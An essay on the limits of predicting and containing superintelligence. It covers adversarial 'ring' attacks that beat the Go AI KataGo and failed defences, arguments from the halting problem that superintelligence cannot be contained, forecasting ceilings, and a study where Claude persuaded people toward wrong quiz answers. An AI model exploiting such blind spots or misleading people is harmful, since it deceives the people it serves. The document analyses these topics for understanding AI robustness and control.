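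One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned its strategy. Without computer help, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. So people could predict a superhuman player's behaviour quite well once they knew its weakness. This doesn't contradict Vinge's principle, because KataGo was no more capable than they were in such positions.

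### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The new versions soon learned to beat the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against one of these versions when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was causing the blind spot. Attackers beat all three defences.

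| Defence | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring | 97% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2023 | Modified ring | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, up to December 2023 | A new trick without a ring | 91% | 512 |
| The same, up to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
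| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring from a newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Modified ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because more search usually makes the defender harder to beat. For example, the new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version, but only 4% when that version searched 4,096 positions. The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and blocking any fixed attack took fairly little computation. But each defended program learned to handle the rings it had seen and then misjudged slightly different ones, which people find no harder to deal with. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is at fault, since a program that only plays itself rarely faces a strategy it would never use.

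*ResTNet* (2024) combined the older type of network with a transformer, which significantly reduced a ring attacker's average success rate from about 70%. Tseng and colleagues note that a hybrid of this kind was still vulnerable, though less so.

These results don't show that ordinary people could beat a superintelligence with a simple trick. KataGo was a fixed program that couldn't learn from its defeats, so an attacker could beat it the same way repeatedly. A person who had lost two games to a ring would watch for one in the next game, and a system with general ability presumably would too. Training the ring adversary also took about 2,200 days of computing time on a powerful graphics processor, and anyone who wanted to attack a superintelligence this way would need an unchanging copy to practice against.

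But the results do undermine the inference that a system that beats every human champion will also beat its next opponent. Champions try to play good Go, and hardly any had tried to build the positions in which KataGo plays worse than an amateur. A system's record is a good guide only to its performance in situations like the ones it has already faced, and an opponent who wants to win has a reason to create different ones.

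### Approving a successor without foreseeing its actions

The designer of a capable agent has to decide whether to switch it on without knowing what it will do. In *Vingean reflection*, Yudkowsky uses the title phrase to mean reasoning about an agent whose exact future outputs you can't predict, perhaps one very like yourself. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee the moves it would play against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible moves and ranked the resulting positions. From this they concluded that it was trying to win and was good at it.

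This sort of approval is a statement about every action the agent might take. The designer tries to establish that "whatever move it makes, the move will be legal", rather than that "it will move its knight". In logical terms, Yudkowsky says that a successor's actions should appear only inside quantifiers (expressions such as "for every" and "there exists"). Designers can often establish such a statement. For example, if a chess program checks every move against the rules before playing it, and the checking code is correct, it will never make an illegal move, however brilliant or strange its play becomes.

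People do something similar with their own minds. You can't know what you will think in the next minute, because if you did, you would already have thought it. You still spend another minute on a problem because you trust that your later thoughts will be aimed at solving it.

This trust is surprisingly hard to make fully rigorous. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that works the same way. To approve the successor, it would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent mathematical system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove this about a successor that uses the same system. It could do so for a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff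 studied ways around this obstacle in their work on "tiling agents", which can keep approving successors of the same kind.

A more ordinary difficulty is that developers can't read today's neural networks the way Deep Blue's programmers could read the rules they wrote for judging positions. KataGo's developers knew that they had trained it to win, which gave them a reason to expect strong play, but they couldn't learn from reading the network that it misjudged rings of stones. Their abstract belief about the design was true, but it left out this weakness, which an amateur could exploit.

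### Do mathematical limits rule out prediction?

Some authors have tried to prove that nobody can predict or control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, gives a short proof similar to Vinge's principle. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He accepts that people may predict the outcome, as with Deep Blue, and may guess individual actions better than chance, but he concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".

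Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show that it is impossible to guarantee that an AI is completely safe. People can't predict a strong chess program's moves, but they can be certain that a correctly built one won't make an illegal move. Similarly, one could in principle know that every action an AI might take is harmless without knowing which action it will choose. A guarantee of complete safety may be impossible for other reasons, but Yampolskiy would need a different argument to show this.

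*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) bases its argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a perfect checker could do this. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. It would run forever if the checker's output was "stops", and stop if the output was "runs forever". The checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist.

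Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm. They start with an arbitrary program, sealed off so that it can't hurt anyone, and put it inside a larger program that runs it and then does something harmful. The larger program harms people only if the sealed one stops, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program will harm people would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They add that a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as its input, and conclude that nobody can devise a procedure guaranteed to contain it.

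Alfonseca and colleagues published the final version in a journal in 2021, claiming that "total containment" is impossible in principle. The Max Planck Society's press release had a much broader headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that the core of the argument goes back to Henry Gordon Rice, who in 1953 extended Turing's result from whether a program stops to other properties of what programs do.

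The proof about harm is sound, but it doesn't depend on intelligence. It applies equally to phone apps, and Alfonseca and colleagues say that nobody can prove that opening an app is safe. They show that no single checker is right about every program, which doesn't mean that nobody can be right about a particular program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and then ends will stop.

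Their own example has since come to illustrate the difference. A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of rules for each of its internal states. The busy beaver problem asks how long a machine with a given number of states can run before it stops, starting from a blank tape. No program can answer this for every number of states. In 2016 Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 five-state machines that experts believed would run forever, though they couldn't prove it. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) settled the five-state case by determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The longest-running one that does stop takes 47,176,870 steps. They checked the proof by computer.

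Alfonseca and colleagues could fairly reply that this took decades, for machines with very few rules. They also mention a six-state machine that stops only after more than 10<sup>36534</sup> steps. A large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody should expect to settle every question about one by going through cases. But this difficulty is practical, and it depends a lot on how people build the system.

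Designers can use a checker that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and run only the programs it labels "safe". This will exclude some harmless programs, but it doesn't conflict with Turing's result, because the checker doesn't have to classify every program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make a similar proposal in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but point out that people can build provably aligned AIs from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. They would also require the AI to stop after a finite number of steps.

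Alfonseca and colleagues considered restrictions of this kind but rejected them because they think a machine has to be free of such limits to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is the strongest part of their case, but it is a judgement about engineering that the halting problem doesn't support. A machine may also be able to run any program while still being restricted in what it can do with the results. For example, a web browser runs almost any code that a page sends it, but if it works properly, it stops that code from reading the files on your computer.

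They also claimed that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent, because Rice's theorem rules out a general test for intelligence. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that this misapplies the theorem. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Intelligence probably depends on speed as well, since few people would have been impressed by ChatGPT if it had taken a year to answer each question. Fox shows only that Rice's theorem alone can't rule out a general test, not that one exists.

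Proving that a particular AI is harmless would still be very hard if the AI did anything useful. For an AI that designs medicines, the proof would require a mathematical definition of harm and a model of the human body accurate enough to show what each new drug does. Nobody has either, and solving the halting problem wouldn't provide them.

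## Limits that hold for every intelligence

A superintelligence can't beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses. The game has only 765 possible positions, not counting rotations and reflections, and a patient person can check that neither player ever has to lose. So people can identify some limits on a superintelligence without understanding how it thinks.

Most domains leave more room for skill. A Canadian team proved by computer in 2007 that draughts also ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, but perfect draughts is far beyond a ten-year-old. Nobody has proved the same for chess, though the strongest programs now draw so often that organisers of computer tournaments start them from lopsided positions. In drug design, no one knows of a point where more skill stops improving the results.

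In noughts and crosses, no intelligence can do better than draw against a careful opponent, but a player who knows which traps people fall into will beat careless opponents more often than one who merely avoids mistakes.

### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, but they list six kinds of limit that would apply even to an ASI: physics, real time, physical manipulation, missing information, complexity and logic.

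Physics sets a maximum on how fast information can travel, how fast anything can compute and how much information fits into a given space, and a minimum on the energy a computer needs to erase a bit. Light would take about 0.13 seconds to travel along the Earth's surface to the opposite side and back. People barely notice that delay on a phone call, but it would seem like more than two minutes to a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster, and like a day and a half to one that thinks a million times faster. Faster thinking therefore makes it harder for distant copies of such a mind to work as one.

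Some experiments have to run in real time, so Amdahl's law caps the gain from faster thinking. A simulation can replace an experiment only if it is precise enough, and sufficiently precise simulations of organisms, economies and societies are hard to build.

Matter also takes time and energy to move, and some arrangements of it that are logically possible can't exist in a finite space with finite energy. Ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, however clever the builder is. (A clever builder might use something else.)

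Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. As far as anyone knows, the work of finding the shortest route through a list of places grows extremely fast in the worst case as the list gets longer. But Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often apply only to the worst case, and that real cases can be much easier. In 2006, for example, researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists.

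The limits of logic include Gödel's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem. Like the attempts to prove that nobody can contain a superintelligence, they apply mainly to procedures that must work in every case and have much less bearing on any particular case.

### Missing information

Suppose someone encrypts a five-letter word by shifting each letter by a separate random amount, and never reuses those amounts. Every five-letter word could have produced the encrypted version, so an eavesdropper learns only the word's length. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in the 1940s that no amount of cleverness or computing power helps, so even a superintelligence would have to steal the list of shifts to read the word.

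The weather is a less absolute case. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, an error of size e reaches size E after

d × log₂(E/e) days.

If errors double every two days and the starting error is a thousandth of the size that makes a forecast useless, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measuring everything a thousand times more accurately would add only another 20 days.

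The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in small features such as individual clouds double much faster than errors in large storms. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the last one did. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A superintelligence could not tell a couple whether it will rain on their wedding next June, but it could advise them to hire a tent in case it does.

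Missing data may also explain some failures that look like a lack of intelligence. In a 2024 interview quoted by Joy, a blogger on economics, the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that smarter AI models could unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. He suggested that "maybe the universe isn't that legible". A commenter replied that the universe does behave consistently, so a consistent theory must be possible. But there may be infinitely many ways to combine the two theories, and only new data can show which is right.

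Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* similarly argues that physics, unlike mathematics, relies on experiments to choose between theories. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. We can't tell from that failure whether the model lacked data or ability.

### A believed limit that AI broke

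To prove a limit on how fast a computation can be done, someone has to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. This is so difficult that experts often have to rely on an educated guess.

Schoolchildren multiply two n-digit numbers by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured at a Moscow seminar that no method could do fundamentally better. According to Yeni Akit's *İlkokul matematiğini altüst eden 23 yaşındaki dahi! Bir haftada koca gizemi çözdü!*, a 23-year-old student in the audience, Anatoly Karatsuba, proved him wrong within a week.

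Scientific American illustrates Karatsuba's method with 12 × 34. The school method needs four small multiplications, but three are enough:

1. Multiply the tens digits: 1 × 3 = 3.
2. Multiply the units digits: 2 × 4 = 8.
3. Add the digits of each number and multiply the sums: (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21.
4. Subtract the first two results from the third: 21 − 3 − 8 = 10.
5. Put the pieces together: 300 + 100 + 8 = 408.

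The saving grows with longer numbers, because one can use the same trick again on each of the smaller multiplications.

In 2019 Harvey and van der Hoeven showed, in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, how to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps. For numbers with a billion binary digits, n² is a billion billion, while n log n is about 30 billion. Both figures ignore constant factors, which are so large for the new method that it helps only with extremely long numbers. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen had conjectured in 1971 that this speed was possible, and most experts thought that nothing faster was. Communications of the ACM quoted an expert who said that the state of the art had reached "what people believe is the truth". Spektrum's *Die schnellste Art zu multiplizieren* wrongly reported that Harvey and van der Hoeven had proved that no faster method exists.

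In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that needs slightly fewer than n log n steps. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called it probably the most shocking of the hundreds of results that the company released together, because very few people would have predicted that anyone could beat n log n even slightly. The method has no practical use so far, but anyone who had listed n log n as a limit that no superintelligence could beat would have been wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, another limit that many researchers relied on, was disproved in the same month.

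### A proved limit that few expected

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, especially when they train or run neural networks. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications of individual numbers, or eight when n is 2. In 1969, Strassen tried to prove that two-by-two matrices require all eight, but found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

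Repeating Strassen's trick on larger grids lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.807. For grids with 1,024 rows and columns, this reduces the number of multiplications from 1,073,741,824 to 282,475,249, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

*Matrix Multiplication*, an entry on a site that tracks open problems, lists the best known exponent for multiplying two n-by-n matrices as about 2.3713 as of August 2026. Researchers' working conjecture was that the true value is 2. It can't be lower, because the answer contains n² numbers and a computer has to write them all down. Nobody had proved that it must be higher than 2.

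In October, OpenAI's AI found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can have a lower one. Multiplying two n × n matrices exactly takes at least n<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions and subtractions the method uses. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, that is 2,965,821. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), OpenAI also published a computer-checked version of the proof for calculations without division.

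The proof works by contradiction. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, it starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbours to see whether any item appears twice. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, somebody could use it to combine many such networks into one that is smaller than any network that can do the job, so the faster method can't exist. The complexity researcher Scott Aaronson was most surprised by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2.

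This theorem limits even a superintelligence, because it covers every method that uses the four arithmetic operations to calculate exact answers for all matrices. It doesn't cover methods that give approximate answers or work only for certain matrices, such as those that are mostly zeros, which can take less work.

Such proved limits are rare. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the matrix paper also contains a new limit on Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates like those in a computer chip. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that checking a list of n items for duplicates takes at least n(log n)<sup>a</sup> gates, where a is some positive number. Earlier limits for similar problems grew only in proportion to n. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática*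 (2026), Williams said researchers had regarded the subject as essentially a black hole since the early 1970s.

The new limit is still very far from settling whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. One way to prove they differ would be to show that the number of gates needed for some such problem grows faster than n², n³ and every other fixed power of n. Zamir said that if the chance of someone settling the question was 1% the day before, it might now be 5%.

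### Is there a ceiling on forecasting?

Some proposed limits are practical predictions rather than theorems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Columbia, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and especially those with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think most of the remaining error in both areas is "irreducible" because it comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to that limit.

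A common way of scoring forecasts shows what this means. Suppose that an event has a probability p and a forecaster gives it a probability q. The forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

If an event has a 0.7 probability, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and still gets an average squared-error penalty of 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 gets 0.22. More skill could remove only the extra 0.01, because no forecaster can average less than 0.21.

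Nobody knows p for a real election, and its value depends on what the forecaster can find out. A candidate might have a 70% chance given the published polls, but a 95% chance given what every voter has already decided. A machine that gathered more information could therefore reduce an error that looked irreducible to people.

Some evidence suggests that people have mistaken their own limits for limits of the world. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in a 2015 paper that the best human forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Anyone who had tested only ordinary forecasters might have concluded that the future becomes too random to predict after two months.

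On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants that no AI had won before. In the summer 2025 Cup, a bot that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But the Cup is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and don't work as a team, and its questions cover only about four months and include topics such as the price of oil. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

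A separate Metaculus contest comes closer to testing the prediction, because it compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

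Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts this tie, but a tie would also occur if the bots were on their way to overtaking people. If the bots pull clearly ahead over the next few seasons, Narayanan and Kapoor put the ceiling too low. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their predictions as already false or soon to be, but "already" is too strong for forecasting by teams.

Another test gives some support to the idea of a ceiling. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on its benchmark. *The copier line* notes that of 527 forecasters on that benchmark, 442 did worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. Market prices may already contain most of what anyone can know, or the test may be too noisy to detect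 a small advantage.

Hindustan Times reports that a developer of forecasting bots turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. This suggests that market prices don't reflect everything a forecaster could find out, but with so many people betting, a few will get rich by luck.

Even if forecasts can't become more accurate beyond some point, they can still become faster and cheaper. A forecast from elite human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a government could afford a forecast for every decision it makes.

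### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor object that in many tests of persuasion, participants lose little or nothing by giving in. In some, participants only say whether they believe a claim. In others, they can donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without a machine persuading them.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer to a proper test in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader tried to steer them towards particular answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Claude was more successful than the human persuaders, even when it argued for wrong answers, so the people it misled earned less.

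This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. The human persuaders weren't trained professionals, and the quiz takers lost only small amounts while believing they were choosing the best answer. Getting someone to hand over their savings or sabotage their employer is harder, and researchers can't ethically run that experiment.

### What the limits decide about particular feats

Genewein and colleagues say their list of limits doesn't make it easy to predict whether an ASI could achieve particular feats, such as curing ageing or restoring the climate and wildlife of pre-industrial times. A limit usually applies to one way of doing something, and there may be other ways.

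Returning the carbon dioxide in the air to its pre-industrial level would mean removing about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for separating a thin gas from air, and for this much gas the minimum is about four years of the world's electricity production. Even a superintelligence could not design a machine that separates the gas with less. But some common rocks absorb carbon dioxide in a reaction that releases energy. Spreading crushed rock over fields would avoid the separation step. The rock would have to be ground and transported, but better engineering could reduce the energy needed for both.

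A superintelligence trying to restore lost wildlife could start from the DNA or living relatives that some species left. But many insects and plants died out before anyone described or collected them, and if no trace of their genes survives, no amount of intelligence can work out what they were.

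## The bee and economics comparison

Some writers think people would understand almost nothing about a superintelligence apart from limits like these. They compare a person trying to understand one to a bee trying to understand economics.

### Urban's bumblebee and his staircase

The comparison comes from Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), a two-part essay on his blog, Wait But Why.

Urban imagines an AI that takes decades to reach the level of a four-year-old child. Within an hour of doing so, it produces a theory that unites general relativity with quantum mechanics, and 90 minutes later it is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. He writes that people can't remotely grasp superintelligence of that magnitude, "any more than a bumblebee can wrap its head around Keynesian Economics". The same wording appears in ChatGPT Lab's reprint of the essay, which includes a Japanese translation,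 and in *Superintelligent AI, humanity’s final invention*, a kottke.org blog post.

The words "of that magnitude" are easy to lose when people repeat the line. Urban wasn't describing a system like Osprey, which beats the best people at most tasks by a wide margin. He was describing something 170,000 times more intelligent than a person, although nobody has a unit of intelligence to multiply. (The same passage contains the IQ of 12,952.)

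A bee cannot understand Keynesian economics, but undergraduates learn the basics in a term. John Maynard Keynes developed the theory in the 1930s to explain how an economy can get stuck with high unemployment because people and firms spend too little.

In the second part of the essay, Urban tells a similar story about a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee can learn what a skyscraper looks like, but it can never understand that humans built it. To the chimpanzee, anything that huge is part of nature, so it doesn't even realise that building a skyscraper is possible. Toph's Notes' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a reader's collection of extracts, includes the passage.

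Urban then arranges species on a staircase of intelligence that continues above humans. A machine two steps above us would be only slightly superintelligent, but it would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, and we couldn't understand what it did even if it tried to explain. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quotes a passage in which Urban adds that a machine near the top would be to us as we are to ants, and could spend years trying to teach us the simplest part of what it knew without succeeding.

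### The argument in steps

Urban relies on the pictures to persuade and doesn't set out his reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

1. A bumblebee can't understand Keynesian economics, however patiently somebody teaches it.
2. It can't because it is so much less intelligent than people.
3. A superintelligence could be as far above people as people are above a bumblebee.
4. A gap that large has the same effect wherever it occurs.
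5. So people couldn't understand a superintelligence, however patiently it taught them.

A bee cannot understand economics. The claim about equal gaps has the same problem as Chalmers's AI++, because it compares two distances that nobody has a scale to measure.

Even if the gap between a superintelligence and a person is as large as the gap between a person and a bee, the conclusion depends on why the bee can't understand economics. If it fails because it has too little of some general quantity called intelligence, people could be in the same position relative to a machine that has much more. But the bee may fail because it lacks particular things that people have, such as language. A person who has them then isn't in the bee's position, even if the machine is far more capable.

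### Four ways of not understanding

The argument also uses "understand" for several different things, and a teacher can fix some failures of understanding much more easily than others.

Someone may understand a question and lack only the answer. Before November 2026, mathematicians knew exactly what the Riemann hypothesis stated but not whether it was true. They could understand the result as soon as they heard it, though not the proof.

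Someone may never have thought of a question even though they have all the ideas they need to ask it. Most people, for example, have never asked why a mirror seems to swap left and right but not up and down. They see the puzzle as soon as somebody points it out.

Someone may lack the concepts needed to understand a question. A medieval doctor couldn't have wondered whether a virus or a bacterium had caused an illness. To explain the question, you would first have had to teach the doctor a good deal of biology, which might have taken months.

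The worst case is not noticing that there is anything to understand, like Urban's chimpanzee in front of the skyscraper. People were once in this position with bees. Honeybees navigate partly by the polarisation of light from the sky, the direction in which the light waves vibrate. People can barely see this, and they kept bees for thousands of years without suspecting that the bees could see a pattern in the sky, until Karl von Frisch worked it out in the 1940s.

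When Urban says that a machine's explanations would be hopeless, he must mean that people couldn't acquire the concepts. But a superintelligence would also answer many questions that people already have, and his argument gives no reason to think that people couldn't understand those answers.

### What bees can do

A bee's brain has fewer than a million neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion, according to RMIT University's *Honeybees zero in on nothing*. This ratio of at least 86,000 to one does not mean that people are 86,000 times more intelligent, or that a bee can learn almost nothing.

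In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (2018), Scarlett Howard and colleagues tested whether honeybees could rank zero among other numbers. They trained some bees to choose whichever of two images had fewer shapes, rewarding correct choices with sugar water and punishing wrong ones with bitter quinine. Then, with no reward on offer, they showed the bees a blank image next to one with a single shape. The bees had never seen a blank image in training, but they chose it 63% of the time, according to Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals that get the concept*, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They seemed to treat zero as less than one, which small children find hard.

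The same group later tested honeybees on arithmetic (Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2019, *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn*). Each bee flew into a Y-shaped maze past a card with one to five shapes. It then had to choose the card with one more shape if the shapes were blue, or one fewer if they were yellow.

The wrong answers kept bees from succeeding consistently with simple shortcuts. After three yellow shapes, the right answer was two. If the wrong card also had three shapes, a bee that looked for the most similar card would choose wrongly. If the wrong card had one, so would a bee that always chose the lower number after yellow. Over 100 trials, the average success rate of the 14 bees rose from 50% to about 80%. They then got 64–72% right when tested with a number they hadn't seen in training, The Conversation reports.

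Howard and colleagues had expected each bee to suddenly understand the rule at some point, but the records of individual bees showed no consistent sign of this. They don't claim that bees can do anything harder than adding or subtracting one.

### What the bees may really have learned

Images with more shapes usually also differ in other ways. A square with 2 cm sides has an area of 4 cm², and its edges add up to 8 cm. Four squares with 1 cm sides have the same total area, but their edges add up to 16 cm. A bee that prefers more edge will therefore usually pick the image with more shapes without knowing anything about numbers.

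MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, tested this with 20 honeybees. They taught half to choose more shapes and half to choose fewer, using the kind of images that Howard's group had used for zero. In the first test the bees chose correctly 71% of the time. The researchers then set number against other visual cues by offering two shapes against three, but drawing the two so that they had more edge, covered a wider area and alternated more between light and dark. About 63% of the bees' choices followed these other cues, though bees that had learned about number should have kept choosing by number.

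MaBouDi and colleagues also simulated a network of nine neurons that responded only to the alternation of light and dark. The network learned to pick "more" or "fewer" and ranked the blank image correctly. It didn't need a concept of zero for this, since a blank image has no alternation.

Howard and several of her co-authors replied five years later. Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), in *Stimuli that fit*, recalculated how the images would look to a bee, whose eyesight is much blurrier than a person's. According to ScienceAlert, the link between more shapes and a busier image became much less consistent once they did so. They concluded that bees really do process number, and Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* says that the evidence for this is now stronger than before. (Howard works there.)

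This is a good answer to the suggestion that bees simply choose the busier image. It doesn't by itself explain why MaBouDi's bees mostly chose against number when the cues conflicted, because the images also differed in edge length and in how widely the shapes were spread. Bees may be able to use number but prefer an easier cue when one is available.

Even real counting might require very few neurons. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, Vera Vasas and Lars Chittka, who studies bee intelligence at Queen Mary University of London, showed that four simulated neurons can estimate the number of items by inspecting them one at a time. In *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, Chittka and others found that bumblebees do scan items this way. A bee could therefore get the right number without any general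 idea of what a number is.

The dispute matters for Urban's comparison because it shows how hard it is to tell what an animal has understood from its success at a task. The same is true of people, since a student can get full marks on a Keynesian exam question by memorising a formula.

### Learning from a teacher

Some of Chittka's experiments suggest that bees can learn more from others than they would ever find out alone. In 2017 Olli Loukola, Chittka and colleagues taught bumblebees to roll a small ball to a target for sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls. When their turn came, they mostly used the nearest ball, so they had learned the goal rather than just copying the movements.

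Alice Bridges, Chittka and colleagues went further in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024). They built a box that a bee could open only by pushing a blue tab out of the way and then pushing a red one. The first push brought no reward. Bees that had the boxes for up to 24 days without a demonstrator never opened one. The researchers managed to train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first push. But a third of the untrained bees paired with a demonstrator learned both steps without ever being rewarded for the first.

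Each of those bees had always been strong enough to push the blue tab, but needed other bees to give it the idea of trying. What a mind discovers alone is therefore not a safe guide to what it can learn. Still, nobody has found a way to teach a bee about unemployment.

### A beehive in an almond orchard

Most honeybees in the United States take part in an economy whether or not they understand it. Every February, beekeepers truck roughly 2.5 million hives to California's almond orchards, some from as far away as Florida. Most almond varieties need pollen from a different variety, and growers rely on bees to carry it. Urban's example is a bumblebee, which would more likely be used to pollinate tomatoes in a greenhouse.

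Almond growers usually rent about two hives an acre, and in recent years a hive has cost around $200 for the few weeks of the bloom. At that rate, a grower with a 100-acre orchard rents 200 hives for about $40,000. If each acre yields 2,000 pounds of almonds that sell for $2 a pound, the rent is a tenth of the orchard's income. California's almond growers together spend about half a billion dollars on hives each bloom.

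The economist Steven Cheung studied an earlier version of this market in *The Fable of the Bees* (1973). In 1952, the economist James Meade had used apple orchards and bees as an example of a benefit that nobody pays for, since beekeepers get the nectar from the blossom free. Cheung asked beekeepers and growers in Washington State what they did and found that they had long paid each other, sometimes under written contracts that specified how strong the colonies had to be, when they would arrive and how the grower would protect them from pesticides.

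Who paid depended on how much honey the crop gave. Growers had to pay for bees if their crop needed them but gave little honey. If the crop gave a lot of honey, the beekeeper often paid the landowner for a place to put the hives. Neighbouring growers also expected each other to rent a fair number of hives, because bees fly into nearby orchards too.

A bee can detect many of this market's effects. It experiences the darkness and shaking of the truck, and then an unfamiliar place full of blossom. It can tell how sweet the nectar is and how far it is from the hive. If almond prices rise and growers rent more hives, the bee will find less nectar because other bees have already emptied more of the flowers.

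A bee in an almond orchard can't detect the pollination contract, the fee or the fact that somebody owns it. It also can't find out that the fee has risen, or why. In 2004 growers paid under $60 a hive on average, and within two years they were paying well over $100, because they had planted more almonds while beekeepers were losing colonies to disease and parasites.

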